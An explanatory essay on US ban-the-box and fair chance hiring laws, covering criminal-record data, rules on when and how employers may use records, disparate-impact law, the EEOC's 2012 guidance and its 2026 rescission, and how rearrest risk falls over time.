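# Ban-the-box and criminal-record rules in hiring as a model for limiting what decision systems may use

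## Criminal records in hiring and three ways to restrict them

A ban-the-box law stops employers from asking about criminal records on a job application, or makes them wait until a later stage of hiring. The "box" is the yes-or-no tick box beside the question about past convictions. Granik and Kulow (2026), in *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination*, count 37 US states and more than 150 cities and counties with such a law. Many of these have become fair chance laws, which delay the question and also limit how an employer may use a record, or require reasons for a refusal. Other laws seal or erase the record.

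These laws all restrict information that many employers want, so they provide a long-running test of how decision makers respond when they can't legally use a fact they would like to use. An employer might decide without the fact, guess at it, or find it another way. The same question now arises with software that ranks job applicants, since a legislature or a company can order that an attribute be kept out of a model's data, much as it can order that a question be removed from a form.

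### What a record contains

A federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes* (2011), defines criminal history record information as what criminal justice agencies record about an identifiable person: arrests, formal charges and their outcomes, sentencing, correctional supervision and release. An arrest shows that police suspected someone, and a charge is a formal accusation. Only a conviction means that a court found the person guilty or accepted a guilty plea. The sentence that follows may be a fine, probation, or time in a local jail or a prison.

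Convictions are divided into felonies, which typically carry a possible sentence of more than a year in prison, and misdemeanors, which carry less. Even a felony conviction is only a loose guide to what somebody did. Shannon, Uggen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Growth, Scope, and Spatial Distribution of People With Felony Records* that felonies range from marijuana possession to homicide, and that most people with a felony conviction never go to prison. They estimate that 19 million people in the United States had a felony conviction in 2010, while 7.3 million had ever been in prison.

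The files are also incomplete. Each state keeps a central repository of records, usually tied to fingerprints, and an FBI index links the repositories so that states can find each other's records. In *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, Goggins and DeBacco (2024) asked the officials who run the repositories what share of the arrests on file include the outcome of the case. The average was 73%, though states do not all calculate the share the same way. Iowa reported 98% and Mississippi 17%. When the outcome is missing, someone reading the file cannot tell whether a court dismissed the case.

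Almost all convictions come from plea bargains, in which a defendant admits to a lesser offense in return for a lighter sentence. Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner (2026) note in *Mass Incarceration* that the lesser offense may belong to a different category, or may be one the person did not commit. A "theft" conviction on an employer's report is therefore probably still informative, but it may not accurately describe what the person did.

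### How and when employers find out

An employer hiring for an ordinary job sorts the applications, calls some people back and interviews them. It may then make a conditional offer, which stands unless the background check that follows gives a permitted reason to withdraw it. If nothing in the check stops the hire, the person starts work. Many employers merge or skip steps, but the order matters because the box on the application shows them the criminal record during the first sort, when they may spend little time on each form.

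For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr sent thousands of fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City. The application forms that asked about criminal records overwhelmingly asked about convictions, not arrests, and most asked only about felonies. Many employers' forms didn't ask about records, even where the law allowed it.

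Background checks are common and, unlike the box, don't rely on the applicant's honesty. Granik and Kulow cite a 2012 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management in which nearly 70% of employers ran criminal checks on all their applicants. Many employers buy a report from a screening company, which can count as a "consumer reporting agency" under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* lists the duties this brings, including following "strict procedures" so that public-record information in employment reports is complete and up to date.

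Under the same act, a screening company must leave arrests older than seven years out of its reports but may include convictions of any age, according to a guide from the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (1994, revised 2019). The seven-year limit does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more, and the act does not cover employers that search records themselves.

Fingerprint checks through the state repositories are the other main route. Goggins and DeBacco report that the repositories processed about 15.5 million sets of fingerprints in 2022 for employment, licensing and regulation, compared with 8.5 million for criminal justice. Fingerprints link a record to one person, while a search by name and date of birth is less reliable because people can share both, so it can attribute a stranger's conviction to an applicant.

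### How many people have a record

Granik and Kulow give the usual figure, that one in three American adults, or nearly 80 million people, have a criminal record. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a record. When New York's governor Andrew Cuomo used a similar figure, Clark (2017), in *How many U.S. adults have a criminal record?*, rated his statement half true because of how a record is defined. The FBI counts anyone arrested on a felony charge, whether or not they were convicted.

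Nobody knows exactly how many people have a criminal record. State repositories hold files on 116.4 million people, but Goggins and DeBacco warn that this total includes the dead and counts some people once in each of several states. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Population Estimates to Maximize Policy Impact* (2024) adjusts for deaths, moves between states, deportations and repeat convictions, and estimates that at least 71 million people had a state record in 2019. About 46 million of them had a misdemeanor conviction and about 21 million a felony conviction (some had both), while more than 10 million had only an arrest that never led to a conviction. The organization's estimates are used to campaign for laws that clear records, though its method mostly errs toward lower numbers. "One in three" is a fair summary if arrests count, but it is far too high as an estimate of people with a serious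 conviction.

Black people are much more likely to have a criminal record. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of the Black population has a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. That estimate comes from an early version of the research by Shannon and colleagues. In the published version, the shares for 2010 are about 23% of Black adults and 6% of other adults. Among men, they are 33% of Black men and 13% of all men. The Clean Slate Initiative estimates that almost half of Black people of voting age and 27% of white people have a record of some kind.

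Shannon and colleagues based their estimates on yearly counts, going back to 1948, of people leaving prison or entering jail or probation for a felony. From each year's group they subtracted those who had probably died, left the country or returned to the system, since those who returned would be counted again later. The results are sensitive to the assumed rate of return, so they are best read as approximate. Shannon and colleagues also caution that their estimates measure punishment. Differences in conviction rates between races reflect discriminatory treatment by police and courts as well as differences in behavior, and the estimates cannot separate the two.

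### Timing, use and removal

Laws restrict the use of criminal records in hiring in three ways, and one applicant's case shows how they differ. Suppose a 31-year-old woman applies for a job in a warehouse that ships electronics. At 23 she pleaded guilty to theft and served a year on probation, and she has had no trouble since. With no restriction in place, the application form asks whether she has a criminal record. If she ticks "yes", the employer may reject the application without reading the rest. If she ticks "no", the background check will probably reveal her conviction. The federal seven-year limit does not help her, even though her conviction is eight years old, because it covers arrests and not convictions.

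A timing rule governs when a decision maker may learn a fact. Ban-the-box laws are timing rules, and the length of the delay varies. When Agan and Starr ran their experiment, New Jersey allowed employers to ask about criminal records after the first interview, while New York City made them wait until after a conditional offer. For the federal civil service, eCFR's *Limitations on criminal history inquiries* also bars agency staff from requesting an applicant's criminal history before a conditional offer, whether in speech, in writing or through a website. If the warehouse is under a rule like that, its manager reads the applicant's application and meets her before hearing anything about a theft. Once the check comes back, a pure timing rule no longer restricts the manager, who may withdraw the offer because of the conviction unless another law prevents it. The delay is meant to make the manager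 slower to do so, having already chosen her.

A use rule governs how a manager may use a criminal record, whenever the manager sees it. Some use rules are flat prohibitions, such as the laws Granik and Kulow describe that keep arrests or juvenile records out of hiring decisions altogether. Others call for an individualized assessment, a case-by-case judgment of whether the conviction bears on this job, given the offense, the time since and the duties. New York required employers to consider whether a conviction was relevant to the job long before it had any ban-the-box law. For the woman at the warehouse, such an assessment could go either way, because theft is clearly relevant to working around shelves full of phones, but her eight clean years count in her favor. The case for refusing her would be weaker if the same company wanted her to answer billing questions by telephone. Use rules are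 hard to enforce because no one else can observe how the manager weighs the conviction, and a manager who rejects her over the theft can give a different reason.

A removal rule seals or erases a criminal record so that later decision makers should not find it. Sealing keeps the record but restricts who may open it. Many states call erasing it expungement, though states use these words loosely. Goggins and DeBacco found that 48 states and the District of Columbia have procedures for one or both. In the jurisdictions that keep count, officials sealed nearly 1.2 million records in 2022 and expunged more than 414,000. If the theft qualifies and the state has cleared it, the warehouse's check should come back empty, so the manager would have no record to consider. But a screening company that collected the court record three years ago may still have a copy in its database, and the applicant then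 depends on that company to keep its files current.

One statute can contain more than one of these rules. A typical fair chance law combines a timing rule with a use rule, so the warehouse would have to wait until the conditional offer to see the record, and then justify withdrawing the offer. The rules are still worth distinguishing because an employer's opportunities to get around them depend on whether it sees the record a few weeks later, never sees it, or sees it but must follow rules on how to use it.

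### Race, convictions and proxies

Some laws require employers to disregard race and some require them to disregard criminal convictions, but for different reasons. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of race, which is a protected trait. Agan and Starr explain that the ban holds even when a generalization about a group is accurate. They cite a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a Los Angeles utility had based its pension terms on the fact that women live longer than men on average. The court ruled that the utility could not rely on this generalization, even though it was accurate.

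A conviction is something a person has acquired, and it can be relevant to a job. Few people would object if a nursing home asked whether an applicant had been convicted of abusing patients. But conviction rates differ greatly by race. If the warehouse's applicants resembled the adult population, a policy of refusing everyone with a felony conviction would exclude about 23 of every 100 Black applicants and 6 of every 100 others, even if no one considered race.

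In discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when a manager accepts a white applicant with a theft conviction and rejects a Black applicant with the same one. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. The warehouse's blanket refusal may be disparate impact, depending on how well the company can defend the rule as necessary for the work.

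Even when the record is hidden, other facts on the application may hint at it. These facts are proxies, meaning permitted information that is correlated with forbidden information and can stand in for it. Agan and Starr gave some of their fictitious applicants a one-year gap in employment, or a high school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma, because an employer might read either as a sign of time in prison. A name or an address can suggest race, which is correlated with having a record. An employer who can no longer ask about records may therefore judge applicants by the average for their group, which economists call statistical discrimination.

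Race is a crude way to identify people with felony convictions. According to figures from Shannon and colleagues, about 77% of Black adults have no felony conviction, and roughly 64% of adults with one are not Black. A manager who rejected Black applicants to avoid felony records would be wrong about most of them and would also be breaking the law. But a manager who is sorting several hundred applications and cannot see criminal records may still be tempted to use race because the two are correlated.

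## Rules on when an employer may ask

Hawaii passed the first ban-the-box law in 1998, when it added criminal records to its fair employment law. Public and private employers there may not ask about an applicant's record until they have made a conditional offer. New York and Wisconsin already limited how employers could use a record, but according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Fair Chance Employment & Occupational Licensing*, Hawaii was the first state to address rejections at the start of hiring. Employers in Hawaii may withdraw the offer only over a felony conviction from the past seven years or a misdemeanor conviction from the past five, and only if the conviction has a "rational relationship" to the job. The warehouse applicant's theft conviction is eight years old, so an employer could not withdraw an offer because of it.

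The campaign that gave these laws their name began several years later in California. Granik and Kulow write that All of Us or None, a grassroots organization led by formerly incarcerated people and their families, started work in San Francisco and Alameda County in 2005. Its slogan, "ban the box", refers only to the tick box on the form. Taken literally, that is a smaller change than Hawaii had already enacted, and many of the laws that followed were weaker than Hawaii's.

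Most states first applied these rules to government jobs, perhaps because a governor can issue an executive order to state agencies without asking the legislature. At least ten states have a timing rule made this way. Other places also cover private employers. Massachusetts removed the criminal-record question from most public and private employers' forms in 2010. Washington, D.C. started with its own government that year and later added private employers with more than ten workers. California's Fair Chance Act, in force since 2018, covers public employers and private employers with five or more employees.

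In late 2015 President Obama directed federal agencies to wait until after an offer to ask most applicants about criminal records. Congress made this policy law in the Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act, which President Trump signed in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill. The act took effect in 2021 and also covers federal contractors. Contractors and their employees outnumber federal employees by more than two to one, according to the estimate Granik and Kulow cite.

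### Three versions of the delay

The simplest timing rule only removes the question from the application form, so it is easy to get around. Granik and Kulow describe Connecticut's law, which covered only the application, so an employer could ask about convictions as soon as the applicant had submitted it. If the warehouse were in a state with such a rule, its manager could email every applicant a question about criminal records that same afternoon and sort the applications by the answers. The manager could then legally reject the woman with the theft conviction before reading about her work experience.

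More than 20 states now require a longer wait, most often until the interview stage. This gives applicants a chance to make an impression, but employers can still use the record when they make their final choice. Many interview all their candidates and then run checks on the promising ones before choosing. Suppose the warehouse has two finalists of about equal ability, and the manager learns from the check that one has a theft conviction. He can hire the other and say, perhaps sincerely, that the other seemed a better fit. The rejected woman has little hope of proving otherwise. Where several people make the final choice, some may never have met her, and they may learn about her record at the same time as everything else about her.

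The strictest version, which Hawaii started with, requires the employer to choose someone before it can look at their criminal record. The main advantage is that the reason for a refusal becomes much easier to identify. An applicant who hears nothing after an interview could have lost out for any number of reasons. If the warehouse offers the woman the job on Monday, receives her background check on Thursday and withdraws the offer on Friday, the most likely reason is the conviction, because it is the main thing the manager has learned in between. She or a government agency can use that sequence as the basis for a complaint. Granik and Kulow cite Herring and Smith (2022), who studied people on probation in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that a withdrawn offer was by far the most transparent form of discrimination their respondents experienced.

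The evidence is weaker when the employer checks several things at once. If the same report covers the applicant's job history, the employer can blame the withdrawn offer on a wrong date in her résumé. It can also claim that it no longer needs to fill the position. Some states therefore require employers to give their reasons in writing, which at least commits them to one explanation.

All three versions have exceptions. An employer can usually ask at the start if another law bars people with certain convictions from the job, as is common in child care and banking.

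### Whether it is harder to reject someone after meeting them

Supporters of timing rules also argue that "rejection is harder once a personal relationship has been formed," as the lawyer Margaret Love wrote in a line that Granik and Kulow quote. A manager who reads "theft" on a form knows almost nothing else about the applicant. After an hour's conversation, the manager knows many other things about the applicant and has to disappoint someone they have met.

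*Fair Chance Act Failures?*, by Oselin, Ross and colleagues, offers some evidence for this. It cites audit studies, in which researchers send testers to apply for real jobs, and reports that applicants with records had better odds of a callback if they had dealt with the hiring manager in person. Part of the difference may be that employers who stop to talk to applicants are more open-minded to begin with.

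An employer may also have practical reasons not to withdraw an offer. It has paid for interviews, and its second choice may have taken another job. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center argues that this makes the laws "to a considerable extent self-enforcing", since an employer has a financial reason to overlook a conviction that doesn't matter much. But the argument is weaker for jobs where applicants are easy to replace, which are often the jobs that people with records apply for. Critics add that delaying the question may also lead applicants to spend weeks on an application that was always going to fail.

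Employers do withdraw offers. Herring and Smith surveyed 351 people on probation, and among those who had applied for a job in the past five years, more than half said they had lost an offer after a criminal background check. People on probation have recent convictions, so they are probably the group employers are least willing to keep. The figure also doesn't measure how many other offers survived a check.

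Oselin and colleagues tested whether an employer that has withdrawn a job offer can be persuaded to renew it. In 2021 they surveyed 524 people involved in hiring in Riverside and San Bernardino counties, east of Los Angeles. (The paper's abstract gives 542, but the two groups recruited total 524.) Each read about an applicant who had lost a conditional offer because of a conviction for aggravated assault, then rated how likely they were to offer him the job again, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

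When the assault was 18 months old and Jon made no appeal, the average rating was 2.48. It rose to 2.98 when he wrote a letter accepting responsibility and describing how he had changed, and to 3.32 when he sent the same letter five years after the assault. Even the highest average was close to the neutral midpoint. The letter worked better on people who were already fairly willing. Among respondents who would have considered someone with a record for their last entry-level vacancy, 69% said they would probably rehire Jon after his appeal, compared with 39% of the others. None of the respondents had met Jon, so the experiment can't show how much an interview would have helped him.

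### Which employers have to wait

Granik and Kulow's count of 37 states comes from a 2021 guide by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group. The total still appears to be right. As of May 2026, the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *50-State Comparison* described a statewide timing rule in 35 states. Its entries for Minnesota and New Hampshire mentioned none, but Granik and Kulow list both among the states that make employers wait until after an interview. The 13 states without a rule are Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Mississippi, Montana, South Carolina, South Dakota, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming.

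In 22 of the 37 states, the statewide rule covers only public employers, and sometimes only the agencies that answer to the governor. The other 15 also cover private employers, which offer most jobs. So although four-fifths of Americans live somewhere with a ban-the-box law, by the guide's estimate, many of them would still find the box on an application for a job in a shop or factory.

The 15 states differ in how long private employers must wait before asking. The table combines the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's comparison with Granik and Kulow's list and a recent change in Washington.

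| When most private employers may first ask | States |
|---|---|
| After the initial application | Colorado, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Mexico |
| Around or after the interview, or in some states once they judge the applicant qualified | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| After a conditional offer | California, Hawaii, Washington |

Washington joined the strictest group on July 1, 2026. Until then, its employers could ask about criminal records once they had judged an applicant otherwise qualified. Fliegel and Kaldor, in *Washington’s Amended Fair Chance Act Will Impose Additional Obligations on Covered Employers*, explain that most employers must now make a conditional offer first. An employer that wants to withdraw the offer because of a record must tell the applicant which record it is relying on and hold the job open for at least two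 business days so the applicant can correct or explain it. If the employer still withdraws the offer, it must give its reasons in writing. The amended act also raises the penalties, which apply separately for each applicant and each violation.

New York State has no timing rule for private employers, but New York City's Fair Chance Act of 2015 includes a conditional-offer rule that covers both private and public employers. The city has since amended the act, and its Commission on Human Rights gave final notice on October 7, 2026 that it had adopted rules to implement the amendments, according to Littler's *New York City Commission on Human Rights Adopts Final Rules Implementing Amendments*.

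Some states prevent their cities from adopting ban-the-box rules. Indiana has an executive order covering its own agencies, but a state statute forbids local rules. Austin, San Antonio and several other places in Texas had passed ordinances, but Richards, in an article for the law firm Dykema, writes that a 2023 state law limiting local regulation effectively nullified them. A trial court found that law unconstitutional, and the state appealed.

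The Texas legislature also considered statewide rules in 2025. One bill would have made public employers wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal records. It passed the House on May 12 and went to a Senate committee the next day, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2025). Another bill, which would also have covered private employers, got no further than a House subcommittee, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2466* (2025).

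The federal act does not cover private employers without federal contracts. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, withdrew its guidance on criminal records in October 2026, but SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) notes that state and local hiring laws still matter.

### Whether employers obey

Anyone can check whether an application form asks about convictions, and employers seem to follow that part of the law. According to Oselin and colleagues, *Before and After Ban the Box* (Schneider and colleagues, 2022) found that the vast majority of the Minnesota companies it studied had removed the question, but their hiring practices and attitudes toward people with records stayed much the same. Many had complied without changing how they used applicants' records later in the hiring process.

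It is much harder to observe whether a manager has searched for an applicant online. In their California survey, Oselin and colleagues asked when respondents typically looked into an applicant's background. About 35% said they did so before the interview and another 45% between the interview and the offer. Only 16% waited until after an offer, as the Fair Chance Act requires, and 4% never looked. Oselin and colleagues conclude that close to 80% were violating the act.

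That figure is probably too high. The survey counted any search that might turn up a criminal history as looking into someone's background, even a Google search of the person's name. A manager who searched for an applicant's professional profile could have answered yes without trying to learn about convictions. Some respondents may also have been thinking of calls to references, which more than half of their employers made. And almost a third worked in education, health or public services, where more jobs are exempt from the act. On the other hand, people are usually reluctant to admit to breaking the law. The respondents came from commercial panels and business lists and chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical of the region. Still, if most managers obeyed the law, a great many respondents would have had to misunderstand the question to produce this result.

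About half of the respondents said their employer had changed its hiring policy in response to the act, but these respondents were no less likely than the others to look applicants up early. A human resources department can reschedule its formal checks, but it has less control over what a manager looks up between interviews.

This weakens the main advantage of the conditional-offer rule. Applicants can infer the likely reason for a withdrawn offer only if the employer waited until after making it to check their records. A manager who searches for the warehouse applicant's name before the interview can decide not to call her, and she'll never know that the theft was a factor. Enforcement depends largely on complaints from applicants, who are most likely to complain about employers that followed the required order and then withdrew an offer.

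Public agencies can investigate without waiting for a complaint about a particular job. In 2018 the Massachusetts attorney general cited or warned more than 20 Boston businesses for breaking the state's ban-the-box law. They can bring such cases much more easily over a question printed on a form than over a private internet search.

### What applicants in Boston thought of the law

The people these laws are meant to help often haven't heard of them. For *It's a start* (2026), Denver, Brunson and Navarro interviewed 97 formerly incarcerated adults in the Boston area in 2021 and 2022, more than ten years after Massachusetts banned the box. Only about a quarter knew of the policy. In Herring and Smith's San Francisco survey, the figure was 20%.

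Once the interviewers had explained the law, most people thought it was a good idea that didn't go far enough. One man, whom the researchers call Lucas, described it as among the best things the state had done for people coming out of prison. But when they asked whether it would help anyone get a job, he paused and said only that "it's a start". An employer had once asked him about convictions the day before his training, and he lost the job when he said he had one.

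Others were blunter, including a man called Brian, who said the law was "just putting off the inevitable". Some preferred to mention their record early to avoid wasting their time. Sebastian expected employers to check after the interview and then give a different reason for turning him down. Granik and Kulow find much the same weakness in laws that delay the question only until after the interview. Massachusetts lets private employers ask even sooner, so the people interviewed in Boston were mostly judging the weakest kind of timing rule. People in California or Hawaii might judge their states' rules differently.

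The interviews also suggest that the box may keep some people from applying at all, so removing it could lead them to apply even if employers treat records exactly as before. Rafael, who had five convictions, said he would be more motivated to fill out an application if he knew it wouldn't ask about his past. Denver and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Vuolo and colleagues (2022), in which formerly incarcerated adults were less interested in applying for a job when they saw a question or statement about background checks.

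An applicant can notice that a form has no box without knowing the law. But someone who has been turned down repeatedly may have stopped looking at forms, and is unlikely to start again because of a law they have never heard of. Denver and colleagues suggest that this lack of awareness may help explain why some studies find that ban-the-box laws have little effect on employment.

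## Rules on what a record may count for

Use rules govern what an employer may do about a conviction after seeing the background check. The main federal one comes from Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, which doesn't mention criminal records. A policy of refusing everyone with a conviction can violate Title VII through its disparate impact by race. This protection is indirect, so an applicant rejected over a conviction has no federal claim just because the decision was unfair or the conviction was irrelevant.

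### Why a blanket ban can be illegal

The legal theory dates from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of what followed, sets out the history. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Court ruled them illegal even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

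Congress wrote this doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a lawsuit now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" for the position and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

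The leading case on criminal records is *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*. Buck Green, who was Black, had applied to be a night clerk, as Judge Matthes noted in an early appeal. Judge Bright (1975) described the railroad's policy as an absolute refusal to consider anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offense. Green had served 21 months in prison for refusing induction into the military, an offense with no obvious bearing on clerical work.

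Over about two years, the railroad's policy excluded 53 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 22 of every 1,000 white applicants. The railroad offered several justifications, including the risk of cargo theft and possible liability for hiring someone violent. These concerns might justify barring some people from some jobs, but the appeals court could not see how they justified barring everyone with a conviction from every job.

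The railroad did not have to ignore convictions altogether. The trial court later allowed it to consider them if it took three things into account, and the appeals court approved that order in 1977. Littler (2012) lists what lawyers now call the Green factors:

- the nature and gravity of the offense or offenses
- the time since the conviction or the completion of the sentence
- the nature of the job

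The factors have no weights or cutoffs, so they do not settle whether ten years is long enough after a robbery, or whether a recent minor offense is worse than an old serious one. Courts elsewhere have also been more lenient with employers. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), a subcontractor of Philadelphia's transit agency had dismissed Douglas El, a 55-year-old who was training to drive vans for disabled passengers, because of a murder conviction from a gang fight when he was 15. The subcontractor's contract with the agency ruled out anyone ever convicted of a violent crime. The appeals court had reservations about such a rule but ruled for the agency because El had not countered its expert evidence. The court suggested that he might have reached trial if he had offered an expert who could testify that, after enough time, a former offender is no more likely than anyone else to commit a crime.

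### The EEOC's 2012 guidance

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) used the Green factors in a 1987 policy statement. In April 2012 it replaced that statement with much fuller guidance, which the commissioners approved four to one. Fliegel, Hartstein and Mora, in *EEOC Issues Updated Criminal Record Guidance*, describe the interest among employers, who had seen Pepsi agree that January to pay $3.13 million to settle an EEOC case over criminal records. Pepsi had been refusing permanent jobs even to people who had been arrested and were awaiting trial.

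The guidance did not prohibit employers from considering convictions. It described two ways the EEOC believed employers would consistently meet the "job related" and "business necessity" test. One was to validate the screen statistically, by showing that the kind of conduct it screened for was related to later behavior at work. Few employers were likely to have the data for this. The federal guidelines on validating hiring tests also require between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, by the Office of Legal Counsel's count.

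The more practical way was a "targeted screen" followed by an individualized assessment. An employer would use the Green factors to decide which convictions were a concern for which jobs, then give each person it screened out a chance to explain why the exclusion should not apply to them. They might point to steady employment since the offense, efforts at rehabilitation or good references, all on the list that the law firm Goodwin quotes in *EEOC Issues Enforcement Guidance on Consideration of Criminal Records* (2012). The EEOC also advised employers not to screen people out for an arrest, though they could ask about the conduct behind it.

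Goodwin objected that this went beyond the case law. In *Green*, the court had accepted an employer that applied the three factors when it made hiring decisions, with no second step. The EEOC acknowledged that Title VII does not always require an individualized assessment, in a passage that appears in the court papers for *State of Texas v. EEOC et al*. Texas had sued because its own laws bar people with felony convictions from some state jobs. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the guidance worked as a binding rule, which Congress had not given the EEOC the power to make under Title VII. The court stopped the agency from enforcing the guidance against Texas. Employers elsewhere could still treat it as a reliable sign of what would get them investigated.

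### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). One of the first cases affected was the EEOC's 2024 suit against the convenience store chain Sheetz. The agency had alleged that Sheetz's criminal background checks excluded 14.5% of Black applicants and less than 8% of white applicants. In June 2025 it asked the court to let it drop the case, citing the order.

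A year later, in an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will start choosing people by race. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

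To avoid this, the office would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. It would treat background checks as "presumptively job-related" and hold an employer liable only for requirements with no plausible connection to the job. In a footnote, the office criticizes an EEOC guide that warned employers about basing decisions on criminal background checks that predict poorly. Under the office's test, the railroad might well have won against Green, because it would have needed only a plausible connection to the job, such as that people with convictions are, on average, a greater risk around cargo.

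On July 1, former EEOC officials, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also object that the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and they worry that its test could let employers adopt untested automated decision systems more freely.

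The rebuttal is stronger on the text of the statute. In 1991 Congress made employers prove that a practice is justified, overriding a Supreme Court decision that had left the burden of persuasion with the applicant. A presumption that background checks are job-related moves much of that burden back to the applicant. It is also odd to call a practice a "necessity" when it need only be "convenient" or "helpful", two of the terms in the opinion. But the constitutional worry predates the current administration. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate safeguards could raise serious constitutional questions.

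The opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Courts can ignore it. The EEOC (2026) has since proposed to stop collecting employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforces. Investigators can use those reports to decide where to look, although the reports do not record why anyone was rejected.

On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the 2012 guidance, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, said the decision would keep its enforcement within the Constitution and "the limits Congress placed on the EEOC's authority". Texas had won on a ground similar to the second reason. The decision took effect immediately. The EEOC said the rescission did not restore the policies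 the guidance had replaced, so the 1987 statement, which also used the Green factors, remains withdrawn.

The advocacy group JustLeadershipUSA (2026), whose founders and leaders are formerly incarcerated people, accused the agency of walking away from millions of workers. It also stressed that the vote did not change Title VII, the court decisions interpreting it, or state and city laws. Applicants can still sue under a disparate-impact theory, but they must now usually do so without the agency's investigators, lawyers or data. A rejected applicant seldom knows how many other people the employer turned away, or their race, so the first step of a lawsuit is hard to complete alone.

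### Stronger state and city rules

State and city rules on how employers may use a criminal record protect people with records directly, so an applicant does not need statistics about race to bring a claim. New York adopted one of the oldest, Article 23-A of its Correction Law, in 1976. It covers public employers and private employers with at least ten employees. They may refuse someone over a conviction only if the conviction has a "direct relationship" to the job, or if hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk to property or to people's safety or welfare.

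An employer must consider eight factors when deciding. They include versions of the three from *Green*, the applicant's age at the time of the offense, evidence of rehabilitation, the employer's interest in protecting property and people, and the state's policy of encouraging employers to hire people with convictions. A rejected applicant can demand a written explanation, which the employer must provide within 30 days.

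An employer that considers all eight factors still has considerable freedom. In *Arrocha v. Board of Education* (1999), New York's highest court upheld New York City's refusal to license a high school teacher because of a nine-year-old conviction for selling cocaine. The court declined to reweigh the evidence in his favor, which the school board had considered and found insufficient given the influence teachers have over students.

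California builds the Green factors into its Fair Chance Act. An employer that wants to withdraw an offer must make an individualized assessment of whether the conviction has a "direct and adverse relationship" with the specific duties of the job. It must tell the applicant which conviction it is relying on and provide a copy of any report. The applicant then has at least five business days to reply before the employer makes a final decision. The reply matters when the record is wrong or misleading. If the report lists a burglary, but the applicant walked into an unlocked garage at 19 and took a bicycle, the employer will only find out by asking.

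Lookback limits, such as Hawaii's, leave less to judgment because they forbid employers to consider convictions past a certain age. Philadelphia shortened its limit for misdemeanors from seven years to four in January 2026. Its limit for felonies is still seven years, and employers may no longer consider any summary offense, the least serious category in Pennsylvania law. Employers must still assess the individual when a conviction falls within the limits.

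A fixed time limit is cruder than an assessment, since a person doesn't change on the day a misdemeanor turns four years old, but it is much easier to enforce. An applicant can show a violation by comparing two dates, without having to prove how a manager weighed the conviction. A screening company can also apply the limit before it sends the report. The manager then never learns of the conviction, so the use rule works much like a removal rule.

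Some limits depend on where the applicant was convicted. San Francisco moved in August 2026 to bar employers from considering certain out-of-state convictions. An applicant may have been convicted in one state of something that is legal in another.

### How risk falls with time

Lookback limits assume that old convictions predict little. The evidence mostly supports this, although the right length depends on the person's history.

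The risk of rearrest is high soon after prison. In *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism*, Alper, Durose and Markman (2018) followed people who left state prisons in 30 states in 2005. Police had arrested 68% of them within three years, 79% within six years and 83% within nine. It is more useful for an employer to know how often people are arrested after they have already stayed out of trouble for a while, because these cumulative figures can make nearly everyone who leaves prison look like a bad risk forever.

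The same figures give a rough estimate of how the risk of a new arrest falls the longer people go without one. Within three years of release, 68% were arrested. Another 11% of the original group had their first new arrest in the next three years, which is about 34% of those not arrested by then. After six years, 21% still had no new arrest, and about 19% of them were arrested in the following three years.

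Part of the decline occurs because the people most likely to offend again tend to do so early and drop out of the group, so those who remain were probably lower risks all along. People also commit fewer crimes as they age. Both explanations make a long clean period informative, so an employer does not need to know which is right.

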